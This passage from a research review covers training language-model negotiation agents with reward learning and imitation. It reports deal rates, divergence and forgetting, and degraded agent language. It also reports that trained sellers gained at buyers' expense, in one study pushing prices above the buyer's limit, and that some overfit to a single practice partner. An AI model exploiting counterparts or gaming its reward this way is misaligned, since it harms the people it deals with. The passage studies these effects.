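| 31B | 0.54 → 0.62 | 26.0% → 99.7% | −0.04 | +0.04 |
| 2.3B, highest rate | 0.42 → 0.47 | 0.4% → 94.2% | −0.11 | 0.00 |

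Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.52 and 0.50 in the same role, so the 4.5B model roughly matched them after training. The two largest sellers learned to open with a concrete offer covering about 70% of the contract's terms on average. They then settled for about 0.13 less, on average, than that offer would have given them. At this learning rate, part of their gain came from better trades between the terms and part came at the buyer's expense. At the lowest rate, around 90% of the gain came at the buyer's expense.

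The smallest model's language deteriorated at the highest rate, as the 2017 agents' language had, but in a new way. The sellers had to follow each message with a line of computer-readable code stating the offer, and in 91.6% of this model's turns, part of the code appeared in the text the buyer read. More than half of its turns began with "I appreciate", compared with 17.5% at the tripled rate.

The trained seller also bargained more stubbornly, and in negotiations that failed, it had kept making counter-offers without conceding. In scenarios where it reached a deal both before and after training, its result improved by about 0.105, but its overall score rose by only 0.050, so lost deals must have cancelled about half of the benefit. The remaining gain was largely specific to one buyer. The seller had practised against two GPT models, and it did much better against the GPT test buyer than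 against Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the two buyers was more than twice as large as for any other version of this model.

An average over the two test buyers would have hidden this weakness. Tabacof and Joglekar recommend testing an agent on partners from more than one model family. They trained each version only once, so the exact differences between sizes are uncertain.

### Why some agents learn to close and others to hold out

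Reward training made agents stubborn in 2017 but too willing to settle in the study by Bergemann and colleagues. The table compares agreement rates before and after reward training.

| Agent | With its practice partner | With others |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 network | 87.9% → 89.9% | People: 76.5% → 67.3% |
| GPT-3.5, original game | 6.8% → 96.4% | People: 13.3% → 76.5% |
| Qwen3-14B seller, after imitation | 49.3% → 99.0% | o3-mini: 41.0% → 95.5% |
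| Qwen3-30B buyer | 73.4% → 92.0% | GPT-5.4: 60.5% → 75.0% |

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, because a deal can earn something for price and walking away earns nothing. That cannot be the whole explanation, since a failed negotiation also earned zero in 2017. The agents' starting deal rates also differed. The 2017 agent already reached a deal with its partner 88% of the time, so it could improve mainly by getting better terms. The Qwen3 seller initially lost half of its deals, so training could improve its results most by reducing those failures.

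When some negotiations fail, GRPO can train a model much more strongly to close deals than to get good prices. In a hypothetical group of eight negotiations, four fail and the other four earn shares of 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65. The average and the standard deviation are both about 0.30, so the best deal gets a credit of about 1.2, the worst deal about 0.8, and each failure about −1. Once every negotiation ends in a deal, credit depends only on price, so training should then favor better prices. The buyer trained by Liu and colleagues followed this sequence, closing more deals in the third phase and pressing for better prices in the fourth. The Qwen3 seller might have done the same with longer training or a larger weight on price.

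Whether holding out increases an agent's reward depends on how readily its partner gives in. The frozen imitation model of 2017 often gave in to demands. GPT-4.1 evidently did not, because the seller that held out against it lost half of its deals. A penalty for failure, such as the 0.3 in the Gemma experiments, makes holding out less attractive. If an agent can have 0.4 for certain or demand 0.8, the penalty raises the success rate at which the two options are equally good from 50% to 64%. Holding out is still the better choice against a partner that gives in more often than that.

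The haggling experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues show how weak a fixed, untrained partner can be. One trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's limit, so the buyer lost money by trading. Messages helped secure these deals. When the researchers removed them, the trained seller's offers stayed as aggressive, but in one condition its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%.

They also trained one model to play both roles against itself. GPT-3.5 had learned to reach deals this way, but this model's deal rate fell by up to 14 percentage points and prices favoured the seller. The difference is consistent with the same explanation: GPT-3.5 started with almost no deals and gained most by making some, while a model that already closes most of its deals can gain only by taking more from its partner. The messages stayed fluent. No people took part in the negotiations.

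It is therefore hard to judge an agent's conduct from its agreement rate without knowing its partner. A rise from 49% to 99% can mean that the agent has learned to cooperate, or that it now accepts poor terms. The Qwen3 seller accepts poor terms. No study has tested whether people would like this seller better than the selective version.

### How far each kind of training moves a model

Lewis and colleagues used imitation to keep reward training close to human language. With large language models, a developer might have to worry more about the imitation stage. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, describe imitation followed by reward as the usual order. They also point out that imitation is mathematically a special case of reward training, with the reward

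$$\frac{\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}}{p_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

Here $y^*$ is the answer in the training data. The numerator is 1 if the model's answer $y$ matches it and 0 otherwise, and the denominator is the probability that the model gives $y$. A training answer that the model would give once in a thousand attempts therefore has a weight of 1,000. Imitation gives the most weight to the training answers the model was least likely to give, while reward training can only strengthen answers the model already gives sometimes.

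In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. For each task, they trained one version by imitation and another with GRPO, without a divergence penalty. When the two performed similarly on the new task, the GRPO version had kept more of its older abilities, such as general knowledge and programming. A model's KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted how much it forgot, accounting for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models.

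An invented example shows why reward training tends to keep a model close to its starting behavior. A model answers a question wrongly 50% of the time, gives correct answer A 30% of the time and gives correct answer B 20% of the time. Rewarding every correct answer removes the wrong ones but keeps the ratio of A to B at 3:2.

| | Wrong | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Divergence from the start |
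|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0 |
| After reward | 0% | 60% | 40% | ln 2 ≈ 0.69 |
| After imitating data that contains only B | 0% | 0% | 100% | ln 5 ≈ 1.61 |

Both trained models are always right, but the second has moved more than twice as far from the starting model. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, training with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the always-right model closest to the starting one.

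They also tested which feature of reward training keeps a model close to the original. A version that imitated only the model's own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, stayed about as close as GRPO. A method that learned from both good and bad examples written by other models moved as far as ordinary imitation. The important feature is that the training text comes from the current model. This may help explain why GPT-3.5's English did not degrade when it trained on its own best games, although it practised in large batches and the researchers did not measure its divergence.

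Imitation can leave a model close to where it started. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate the outputs of a reward-trained one, it lost no more of its earlier abilities than the reward-trained model had. In the image experiment, imitating data chosen to be as close as possible to the starting model did even better than reward training. A developer training a bargaining agent by imitation might therefore do better to collect good negotiations from the model itself than to use ones from DeepSeek-R1, though nobody has compared the two.

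The results may not carry over to bargaining. A mathematics problem has many acceptable solutions, and reward training can settle on the one closest to what the model already does. In a negotiation, a deal worth 8 points beats one worth 7, so training keeps pushing the model towards whatever scores highest with the practice partner, even if that is far from its original behaviour. None of the negotiation studies compared how far imitation and reward training had moved the same model.

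A small divergence also does not guarantee good language. Tabacof and Joglekar applied the same divergence penalty to all of their sellers and recorded each one's divergence from the untrained model. The seller whose messages filled up with code had a divergence of 0.313. The largest seller model had a higher divergence, 0.437, and passed every check the researchers had set in advance, although 30% of its turns began with the same three words. They found these faults by reading transcripts and counting repeated openings.
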